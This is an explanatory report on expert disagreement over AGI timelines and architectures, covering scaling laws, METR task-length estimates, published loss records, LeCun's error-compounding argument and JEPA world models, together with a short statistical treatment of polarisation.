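# Why Experts Disagree About AGI Timelines and Architectures, and How the Public Hears It

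## Terms, positions and what polarisation means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. AI researchers disagree about which methods will produce it and when it will arrive. Their views vary widely, but public discussion often presents them as two opposing camps, one expecting AGI within a few years and the other dismissing the whole effort.

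Three statements from May 2026 illustrate the range of views. Demis Hassabis, who then ran the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, closed the keynote of Google's developer conference by saying that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity", the supposed moment when machines begin to speed up their own development. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who works on rival designs at the start-up AMI Labs, suggested on LinkedIn that current language models are not intelligent, because intelligence is shown by solving new problems without prior training. Oriol Vinyals, co-lead of Google's Gemini models, took a position in between. He said that seven years earlier he would probably have called such models AGI, but that they still could not learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* presented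 the three statements together.

The contrast shrinks a little once the speakers explain themselves. In an interview a few hours after the speech, Hassabis explained that by "singularity" he meant the present era (Albergotti, 2026, *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*). He also thought that an AGI would have to understand the physical world, which is close to LeCun's main complaint about language models. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he admitted that his terms were "a little bit provocative" and said that he wanted governments and economists to start preparing. LeCun grants that language models are useful products, according to the summary of a podcast episode from the same month, Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026). Vinyals appeared on the same podcast the day after Google's conference,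 in *Gemini Co-Lead on World Models, RL's Next Domains & Continual Learning*. He went further than Hassabis, holding that AGI in some meaningful sense may already be here, while Hassabis still expected it around 2030.

### How the models work

The argument is mostly about large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple calculating units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Developers train the network on examples rather than writing its rules by hand. A training algorithm measures the error in each output and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

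Training happens in stages. In the first and largest, pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text across an enormous body of writing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, states that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which can continue almost any kind of text but has not been specifically trained to follow instructions.

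Nearly all LLMs use the same network design, the transformer. Its central mechanism, attention, calculates how much each part of the input matters to the other parts. To process "it" correctly in the sentence "The trophy did not fit in the case because it was too large", the network must draw on "trophy" more than on "case", and attention makes this possible.

After pretraining, developers refine the base model. One important method is reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones so that the model produces more good ones. The reward may come from people who judge which answers they prefer, or from an automatic check, which works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can test whether an answer is right.

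Developers also use reinforcement learning to build reasoning models, which are LLMs that write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. This uses more computing power per query. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about a thing that is dark, lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and invented a justification for each clue. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and settled on the coffee bean. When developers add tools such as a web browser, a memory and the ability to run programs, the model becomes an agent, which can pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision.

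Scaling means improving a model by adding parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), data and computing power while keeping the basic design. For years this mostly meant larger pretraining runs. Since early 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains have come increasingly from refinement after pretraining and from extra computing power when the model is used. Someone who said in 2020 that scaling would be enough for AGI may therefore have meant something different from someone who says so in 2026.

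### Two questions and four positions

The first question in the dispute is whether methods like today's will lead to AGI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, call it arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. In their review for the research organisation RAND (language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed and checked it), they divide the question into whether more computing power will keep improving the models and whether those improvements will add up to general intelligence. A critic can accept that next year's model will predict text better than this year's and still deny that better text prediction leads to AGI.

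The second question is when AGI will arrive. A forecast of that date is called a "timeline", and a single year is a poor way to express one. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 20% chance of not arriving this century. A newspaper could truthfully report either that she expects AGI around 2040, her median date, or that she sees a one-in-four chance of it by 2030, but the two reports would give readers different impressions of her view. Forecasters also need to state which milestone they mean by AGI, since Sarma and colleagues describe eight definitions in use.

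An answer to one question does not fix the answer to the other. A researcher might think that LLMs will suffice but that chips and electricity will hold them back for decades, or that a new design is necessary and somebody is about to find it. Still, the answers tend to go together, and most participants stand near one of four positions:

- Scaling suffices: larger transformers, trained with more computing power by methods of the present kind, will reach AGI.
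- One or two advances are missing: LLMs are a sound foundation, but researchers must still add some ability, such as learning from experience.
- LLMs are the wrong path: AGI requires a design or a learning method that differs in kind from theirs.
- AGI is a bad concept: "general intelligence" does not name a clear target, so a date for its arrival means little.

Sarma and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as an example of the first position. In January 2026 he predicted that models would reach the level of Nobel laureates in multiple fields within one to two years. Vinyals's remarks in May fit the second position.

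LeCun is the best-known proponent of the third position. In Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he argues that machines need a world model, a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts what happens next. A machine with such a model can plan by comparing the likely results of several actions before taking one. LeCun wants world models to learn from images, video, audio and scientific data rather than from huge amounts of text. He told the Brown audience that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, but they would not yet have reached it.

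Researchers who agree that LLMs fall short disagree about what should replace them. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wants a different method from LeCun's. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes his plan for agents that keep learning from their own experience, and reports his estimate that LLMs represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. Others in this group favour neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or formal checkers.

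The fourth position is compatible with any of the others, and LeCun also holds it. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk in which he calls AGI a misnomer, because human intelligence is itself quite specialised, and says he prefers "advanced machine intelligence". He has still given a view on how far off human-level machines are.

The border between the first two positions is also hazy. As Sarma and colleagues describe them, people who think scaling suffices allow for incremental improvements to the design, while their more moderate critics ask for targeted innovations. It is hard to tell the two kinds of change apart. One person may count reasoning models as more scaling and another as the missing advance, and they could draw opposite lessons from the same success. Sarma and colleagues treat their categories as idealised points along a spectrum, and note that individual experts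 often hold hybrid views.

### Four senses of polarisation

Like "AGI", "polarisation" is an unclear term. In *Understanding Polarization*, Bramson, Grim and colleagues distinguish nine phenomena it could describe. For the argument about AGI, it helps to separate four things: a wide spread of opinion, a division of opinion into two clusters, a growing distance between the clusters, and hostility between the people in them.

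Ten invented forecasts show how the first can exist without the second. Imagine that ten researchers each name the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not to exist. Here are two possible sets of answers:

| Pattern | The ten forecasts | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 2028, 2032, 2036, 2040, 2044, 2048, 2052, 2056, 2060, 2064 | 2046 | 11.5 years |
| Two clusters | 2033, 2033, 2035, 2036, 2036, 2056, 2056, 2057, 2058, 2060 | 2046 | 11.5 years |

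The standard deviation, which measures how far forecasts typically lie from the mean, is the same for both sets, so by that measure the two groups of researchers disagree equally. But the clustered set has no forecasts between 2036 and 2056, while in the even spread every forecast is only four years from its nearest neighbour, so any line between "early" and "late" camps would be arbitrary. The even spread is also wider from end to end, at 36 years against 27.

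A simple statistic called the m-value distinguishes one peak from two. It is the total size of the rises and falls in the number of forecasts between successive periods of equal length, starting and finishing at zero, divided by the largest number in any period. The m-value is 2 for a single hump or a flat block, and 4 for two equal peaks with nothing between them. *SimPol* (2026), a study of political belief networks in European countries, cites 2.4 as an approximate threshold for two peaks.

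In eight-year periods from 2027, the evenly spread forecasts give counts of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2, so their m-value is 2. The clustered forecasts give 2, 3, 0, 4 and 1. Their rises and falls sum to 14, and dividing by the largest count, 4, gives an m-value of 3.5, well above the threshold. With so few data points, these values should be read with caution, because grouping the same evenly spread forecasts into ten-year periods from 2025 would raise their m-value to about 2.7, also above the threshold.

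Real opinions show the same independence between spread and division into two camps. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) compares how widely people's political positions spread within each country with how far they form two peaks. Across the 131 countries compared, the rank correlation between the two measures was -0.15, so countries with a wider spread tended to be slightly less likely to show two peaks. This figure doesn't directly measure disagreement among AI researchers, but it does show that a wide spread alone is not enough to establish that there are two camps. Only surveys of the experts can show which of the two patterns their forecasts resemble.

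The third sense, clusters moving apart, requires at least two measurements at different times. In the clustered set, the early group's mean is 2034.6 and the late group's is 2057.4, a gap of 22.8 years. Suppose that a year later everyone in the early group has moved their forecast three years earlier and everyone in the late group has moved theirs three years later. The gap is now 28.8 years, so the groups have diverged, although the spread of opinion within each is unchanged. If instead an impressive new model had led all ten researchers to bring their dates forward by five years, the gap would still be 22.8 years.

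A list of forecast dates cannot show hostility, which political scientists call affective polarisation. Ten forecasters with evenly spread dates may despise one another, and researchers from two distant clusters may write papers together. Strong language is weak evidence of hostility, because it may be aimed at a claim rather than the people who hold it. At Brown, LeCun called the expectation that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". The remark firmly rejects the first position, but it does not show how he regards colleagues who hold it, or how they regard him.

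All four senses concern the researchers, not how divided they look to outsiders. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions form and spread, lists perceived polarisation as a separate topic in political science. One reason perceived and actual polarisation can differ is that opinions on separate issues often go together. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* identifies this sorting as the mechanism behind most accounts of why polarisation seems more severe than measures of spread indicate. In the AI debate, a listener who hears that someone doubts LLMs may assume that the same person expects AGI late or never, and may place them in a camp based on one answer. Selective reporting can have a similar effect. The Decoder reported the views of three researchers in May 2026, but its headline named only Hassabis and LeCun, leaving Vinyals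 to the article itself.

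## The case that scaled language models will suffice

The first of the four positions is the sufficiency claim: scaled transformers, with training methods of the present kind, will reach AGI. Its supporters defend it mainly with measurements, since nobody has a theory of intelligence from which it would follow. The argument has four steps:

1. Adding parameters, data and computing power makes a language model better at predicting text, by an amount that developers can forecast.
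2. A model that predicts text better has more abilities, including some that nobody trained it for.
3. Reinforcement learning and extra computing at answer time turn those abilities into useful work.
4. Developers can keep going until the models cover most or all cognitive tasks, before chips, money or data run out.

Learning to predict text may be a route to intelligence, because predicting it well takes more than knowing which words tend to follow one another. The next line of a chess commentary depends on the position on the board, and the last line of a proof depends on the reasoning above it. Training therefore pushes a model towards whatever internal mechanisms predict such lines well, though how far this goes is an empirical question.

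### What the scaling law predicts

Developers measure how well a model predicts text with a number called the loss. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. A token given a probability of 50% scores 0.69 and one given 10% scores 2.30, so a lower loss means better prediction. Some researchers prefer "perplexity", which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so log-perplexity is the same as the loss.

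In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of various sizes on various amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results. Researchers call it the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model that the team built with its help:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite data. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives the first row below.

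| Parameters | Tokens | Model-size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.038 | 0.163 | 1.89 |

Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters (N) times the number of training tokens (D), so increasing both tenfold takes about a hundred times as much computing. That lowers the loss from 1.94 to 1.81, and perplexity from about 6.9 to 6.1. The law's constants were fitted to one training recipe and one body of text and don't carry over to the models of 2026, but the case for scaling still relies on the law's general shape.

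### From better prediction to new abilities

The formula gives a loss of 1.81 for the larger model, but it doesn't show whether that model can prove a theorem or run a project. The claim that scaled language models will suffice therefore needs a further premise linking loss to ability.

A language model's average loss is only loosely connected to its abilities. Suppose that one token in a hundred decides whether a mathematical argument works, and that a model goes from giving the right token a 10% chance to giving it 90%. Its mathematics has improved greatly, but its average loss has fallen by only about 0.022. Another model could reduce its loss by the same amount by predicting punctuation a little better.

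Supporters point to what the models have learned to do. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a human programmer. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists estimates of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in late 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR first estimated that task length doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for models released in 2024 and 2025 closer to three and a half months, or a tenfold increase each year.

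The latest estimates are imprecise. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few that could establish its upper limit. METR's staff were still struggling with this problem by November, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were rising fast and getting harder to measure.

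Test tasks also differ from ordinary work. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes by recent agents that had passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI to argue that agents manage much shorter tasks in real research than the METR chart implies. At an 80% success rate, the task length inside OpenAI still grew between June and October, but far more slowly than extrapolations from the chart would predict. This objection therefore concerns the pace of progress more than its direction.

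Results in mathematics are easier to check. The blogger thezvi noted in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. No training text contained that proof, so it is good evidence that training on text can lead to abilities beyond repeating it. Specialists have yet to confirm another result from the same month. On 24 November OpenAI published a paper with a model's argument that two square tables of numbers can be multiplied in a number of steps that grows as the 2.25th power of the table's width. The Lean version covers part of the argument. An intermediate step, if it holds, shows that the number of logic gates needed to check a list for duplicates grows faster than the list. Researchers had been looking for a bound of that kind since the early 1970s. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model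 solves 50-year-old computer science problem* recounts that OpenAI didn't announce the bound, and that two computer scientists, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, came across it while reading the paper.

The third kind of evidence comes from AI research. If models can help to find the next improvement, supporters of scaling need not know in advance what it will be. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises METR's 11-week examination of Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the company's use of its own AI. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version, so outsiders have to take much of it on trust.

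The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a more ordinary explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The pace of progress in OpenAI's models similarly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and coding agents were still too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's doubling in late 2025 may be the same benefit of reinforcement learning, arriving later. The two explanations have very different implications for timelines, but both describe progress made with LLMs and current training methods, so either is consistent with the claim that scaled language models will suffice.

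### OpenAI's loss record

To show that better prediction caused the rise in models' abilities, one also needs loss figures for the same models, which companies kept secret until recently. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. They cover models since GPT-3.5 and measure how well each base model predicts a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that was not in its training data.

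Pachocki links the losses to what the models could do. GPT-3.5, at a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could use a chain of thought productively. Major abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. He takes this as a sign that one simple measure accounts for most of what models can do.

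He also accepts that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which loss. That matters because thresholds chosen afterwards can always be made to fit. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, asks how much of the correlation exists only because everything about the models has been improving at once.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his company's own record. Loss is an excellent research tool, writes Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but it leaves out everything that a model gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the exchange, gives these numbers:

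| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different abilities. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet each have a loss of about 0.279, but their scores rise from 130 to 140.5. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound. This counts against the view that pretraining alone determines a model's abilities, but not against the wider claim that present methods will suffice, because those methods include reinforcement learning.

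For METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

Under a Chinchilla-type scaling law, each hundredfold increase in computing power roughly halves the remaining penalties for limited model size and limited data. If OpenAI had been increasing its training compute fourfold every year, making the loss fall seven times as fast with the rest of the recipe unchanged would have required growth of at least 4 to the power of 7, or more than 16,000-fold a year. No company can buy chips at that rate, so something other than steady scaling must have contributed to the faster fall.

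OpenAI attributes the bend mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and to a lesser extent to automation, though it adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. LessWrong commenter gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) thinks a backlog explains most of it. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research and a large stock of unused computing power within a few months. If so, the steep part of the curve reflects catching up and will not last. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend is a measurement artefact, which thezvi considers possible but unlikely.

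Anthropic's losses also fell faster in 2026, on different data, which makes it harder to believe that the speed-up is purely an artefact. They were flat at 0.279 from mid-2024 to early 2025, then fell to 0.250 in April 2026 and to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. But most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 calculations in training, often far less. Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms now matter more than the size of the training run.

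The effects of new ideas and scale are hard to separate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so new ideas were helping throughout the years that people remember as the age of scaling. Many of those ideas also produce large gains only in large models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a design change that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient might make a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. That larger gain requires both the idea and the scale. Companies also use much of their computing power for the experiments that find such ideas.

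The bend therefore counts against the narrow view that developers need only use the same methods with more chips. It doesn't show that AGI needs a different kind of system, because OpenAI has not disclosed which changes produced the bend, and they may all be refinements of the transformer. A sevenfold faster fall in loss also doesn't mean sevenfold faster progress, since METR's analysis, as 机器之心 reports it, found no comparable acceleration in the capability index.

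### Limits of data, returns and evidence

The last row of the Chinchilla table shows why critics worry about the supply of text. With the data held at 1.4 trillion tokens, making the model ten times larger lowers the loss only to 1.89, and even an infinitely large model would stop at about 1.85. People have written a finite amount of text, and they add to it much more slowly than companies build data centres. Once developers have used the good text, the data penalty should stop shrinking.

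Developers have found two ways around this. One is to choose and clean their text better. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used about a ten-millionth of the computing of a training run of 10^26 operations, so the ratio between the two gains may differ for frontier models.

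The other way is to make new data. Synthetic data is text that models write, usually filtered so that only the good part is used for training. Reinforcement learning also creates new material, because the model learns from its own attempts at problems. Neither method is limited by what people have already written, but both need a way to tell good output from bad, which is readily available in mathematics and programming and much scarcer in fields such as management or history. The data objection therefore remains serious, but the shortage is now more of reliable feedback than of text.

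The evidence that AI progress has accelerated is limited but suggestive. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the capability index, found acceleration in three of four measures of ability, at about the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was WeirdML, a test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions.

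Returns diminish under the scaling law. In the worked example, the first hundredfold increase in computing lowers the loss by 0.12 and the next by only 0.06. Pachocki answers that smaller gains in loss will bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor, the loss that remains because some text is unpredictable. He may be right, and the invented example of the one decisive token in a hundred shows how this could happen. But he also says that nobody knows where the floor is, which makes the idea difficult to test.

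Money and chips impose a more practical limit. Headlines in late 2024 declared that scaling had stopped working, and the disappointing release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 seemed to confirm them. GPT-5 then used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* argued at the time that this was a pause. To repeat the old hundredfold jump over GPT-4, OpenAI would have had to use around half of its chips for about three months, while reinforcement learning offered cheaper gains. The loss record has since supported that reading, because pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The limit remains, however, because a hundredfold larger model every two years requires ten times the capacity each year. Epoch AI's Josh You called that unrealistic, and even a fivefold annual increase would be ambitious.

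A deeper objection is that a scaling law is only a curve fitted to past experiments, and no accepted theory guarantees that it will continue. Supporters can reply that the curve has held while training runs grew enormously, and that engineers often rely on regularities they can't explain. This is a reasonable defence of predictions about loss, but a much weaker one of predictions about abilities, where the regularity consists of a few thresholds that researchers identified after the fact. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but he says he doesn't know what they will be, which would make his forecast hard to prove wrong.

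### How "scaling" changed its meaning

In 2022 scaling meant increasing the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) in the Chinchilla formula. Today a developer can increase at least three other things: the amount of reinforcement learning, the supply of synthetic data, and the computation used at answer time, by having the model write a longer chain of thought or generate several answers and pick the best. None of these appears in the formula, and Pachocki notes that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically increases what a model can do without lowering its loss.

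GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but differ little in pretraining loss. thezvi infers from this that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from training after pretraining and from the move to reasoning models. Epoch AI cautions that heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more computing at answer time arrived within the same few months, so their effects are hard to separate.

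Critics of LLMs, such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, think the claim has changed. They say that people who had promised bigger models would be enough saw pretraining stall, adopted a different technique, and called that "scaling" too. If any technique that works is then called scaling, no result can count against the claim that scaling is enough.

The complaint is fair against anyone who said that size alone would be enough, but less fair against those who always expected further training on top of a base model, which was already normal practice when ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Still, the phrase "training methods of the present kind" is loose, and its meaning broadens a little with every new method. The next test is likely to be learning from experience, which Vinyals named as something today's models lack, since their weights generally stay the same after release. Developers might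 supply it with longer memories and more reinforcement learning, which would support the sufficiency claim, or they might need a new learning rule that changes the weights as the model works, which would weaken it. Either result would count as evidence only if people on both sides commit to that interpretation before they know the result.

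## The case that new architectures are needed

People who think AGI needs new architectures rather than LLMs have different reasons, so a good reply to one may not answer the others. LeCun objects to producing answers one token at a time, and thinks text contains too little information about the physical world. Marcus thinks neural networks need explicit rules to handle unfamiliar cases. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, judges intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Sutton wants systems that never stop learning.

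### Do errors compound?

LeCun's best-known argument is a short calculation. An LLM writes one token, adds it to the text so far, and uses the longer text to choose the next. Suppose that each token has a probability e of making the answer wrong, and that these errors are independent of one another. An answer of n tokens is then right with this probability:

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each token has an independent 1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 100-token answer is right 37% of the time and a 500-token answer only 0.7% of the time. LeCun put the formula behind these figures on his slides for a New York University seminar in September 2025 and added that the problem was not fixable without a major redesign, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

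The algebra is correct, so any fault must lie in the assumptions. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model can never recover from one. Dropping the third can change the result completely. Suppose a model on the right track has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token, and a model on the wrong track has a 10% chance of recovering at each token. In the long run, the model is on the right track 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01) of the time, or about 91%, and this figure doesn't fall as the answer gets longer.

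Those rates are invented, but models are known to recover from errors. In the discussion of *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern pointed out that a model can reach a wrong answer in its reasoning and then correct it, so the probability of error can fall as well as rise. A proof checker such as Lean makes recovery more dependable, because it rejects an invalid step and the model can try another. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) restates the compounding argument in a more general form, but it assumes that later tokens never undo an error. That assumption suits a text in which every token counts, but not a chain of thought, where only the final answer matters.

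LeCun's formula also wrongly assumes that errors are independent. Sometimes one error makes others more likely, which is worse for the models than the formula assumes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total of the numbers. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best model answering without a chain of thought made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, the models made more new mistakes, and larger models were no less prone to this.

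Reasoning models did not show the effect. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps in a single turn. Its reasoning version, R1, completed more than 100, and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Sinha and colleagues also solve the formula for task length. A model with an error rate of e per step completes half of the tasks that are ln(0.5)/ln(1 − e) steps long, which is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% would hardly show on a short test, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer.

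In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) dispute the assumption that every token matters equally. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens depend on distant context, and propose a separate error rate for these key tokens. If 45 of the 500 tokens are key, each key token has a 1% error rate and the rest contain no errors, the answer is right 64% of the time. But that improvement comes from assuming fewer errors in total. If the original five expected errors all fell on the 45 key tokens, giving each an 11% error rate, the answer would be right about 0.5% of the time, slightly less often than before. The proposal works only if the number of key decisions grows more slowly than the text, and Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fitted their model to data.

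Whole tasks are a better test than single tokens. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that agents' results on METR's software tasks fit a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. Doubling a task's length would then square the chance of success, as in LeCun's formula, but with minutes in place of tokens. Ord has since concluded that the risk per minute falls as a task goes on.

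*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that success curves of this kind cannot establish that. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour on half of all tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. It would complete 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks, so the second hour would look much safer than the first, even though the risk within each task never changed. Repeated runs of the same task help to separate changes in risk during a task from differences in difficulty between tasks. For five leading models in the older of METR's two data releases, Zhao's estimates suggest that the risk rises during a task, but they depend on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data.

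The theoretical evidence is also mixed. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that a learner could in principle stop small errors from growing, but that efficient algorithms can only partly do so. Long tasks remain harder for agents than short ones. But the idea of a fixed barrier has held up poorly, because the tasks that models could complete, by METR's estimates, kept getting longer while the models still wrote one token at a time.

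### What text leaves out

LeCun bases his complaint about text on a different calculation, which he gave in September 2026 at ECCV, a computer-vision conference. According to Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, he estimated the internet's public text at about 30 trillion tokens, or 10^14 bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. A child's optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second to the brain. Over roughly 16,000 waking hours in the first four years of life, that also comes to about 10^14 bytes. He said in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* that this is only about as much video as people upload to YouTube in half an hour.

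Bytes are a poor measure of useful information, however. Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, while a page of a physics textbook can summarise centuries of observation. LeCun himself bases his design on the premise that much visual detail is not worth predicting. People born blind also develop ordinary intelligence with far less visual data, though they still have touch and movement. The argument is also about training data rather than architecture, so developers can address part of it by training transformers on images and video, as they already do.

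AI models still struggle with physical tasks. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis had nine leading models write code to steer a simulated humanoid robot, as Laurente-Ticong reported in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. All nine steered it through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts and could play a toy piano. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials the models placed only five dishes in the rack.

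Some of the trouble lies in the connection between the model and the machine it controls. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, better control software raised Astra's success at standing three bottles upright from 5 of 10 attempts to all 10, and cut the median time from 16.6 minutes to 4, with no change to the language model.

### World models and how a JEPA predicts

The difficulties with robots are relevant to LeCun's case for world models. He said in January 2026 that he could not imagine building agents that lack the ability to predict what their actions will do, as Kahn (2026) reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. That premise is hard to deny, but experts disagree about whether an LLM can acquire such a world model through text and tools or needs a separate component that is trained differently.

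LeCun's candidate for that component is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An embedding is a list of numbers with which a network represents an input. A JEPA predicts the embedding of what comes next, whereas an LLM predicts the next token and a video generator predicts the next image. Take a robot arm that has to push a cup to a mark on a table. Using the equations in *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026), the process goes like this:

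1. An encoder network, E, turns the current camera image, o₁, into an embedding: e₁ = E(o₁).
2. A predictor network, P, takes that embedding and a possible action, a₁, and calculates the embedding that should follow: ê₂ = P(e₁, a₁).
3. During training, the encoder also embeds the image that really followed, o₂. The training algorithm adjusts both networks to reduce the squared distance between prediction and result, ‖ê₂ − E(o₂)‖².
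4. In use, the encoder embeds a picture of the goal, with the cup on the mark. The planner tries out sequences of actions by feeding each predicted embedding back into the predictor, and looks for a sequence that ends close to the goal's embedding.

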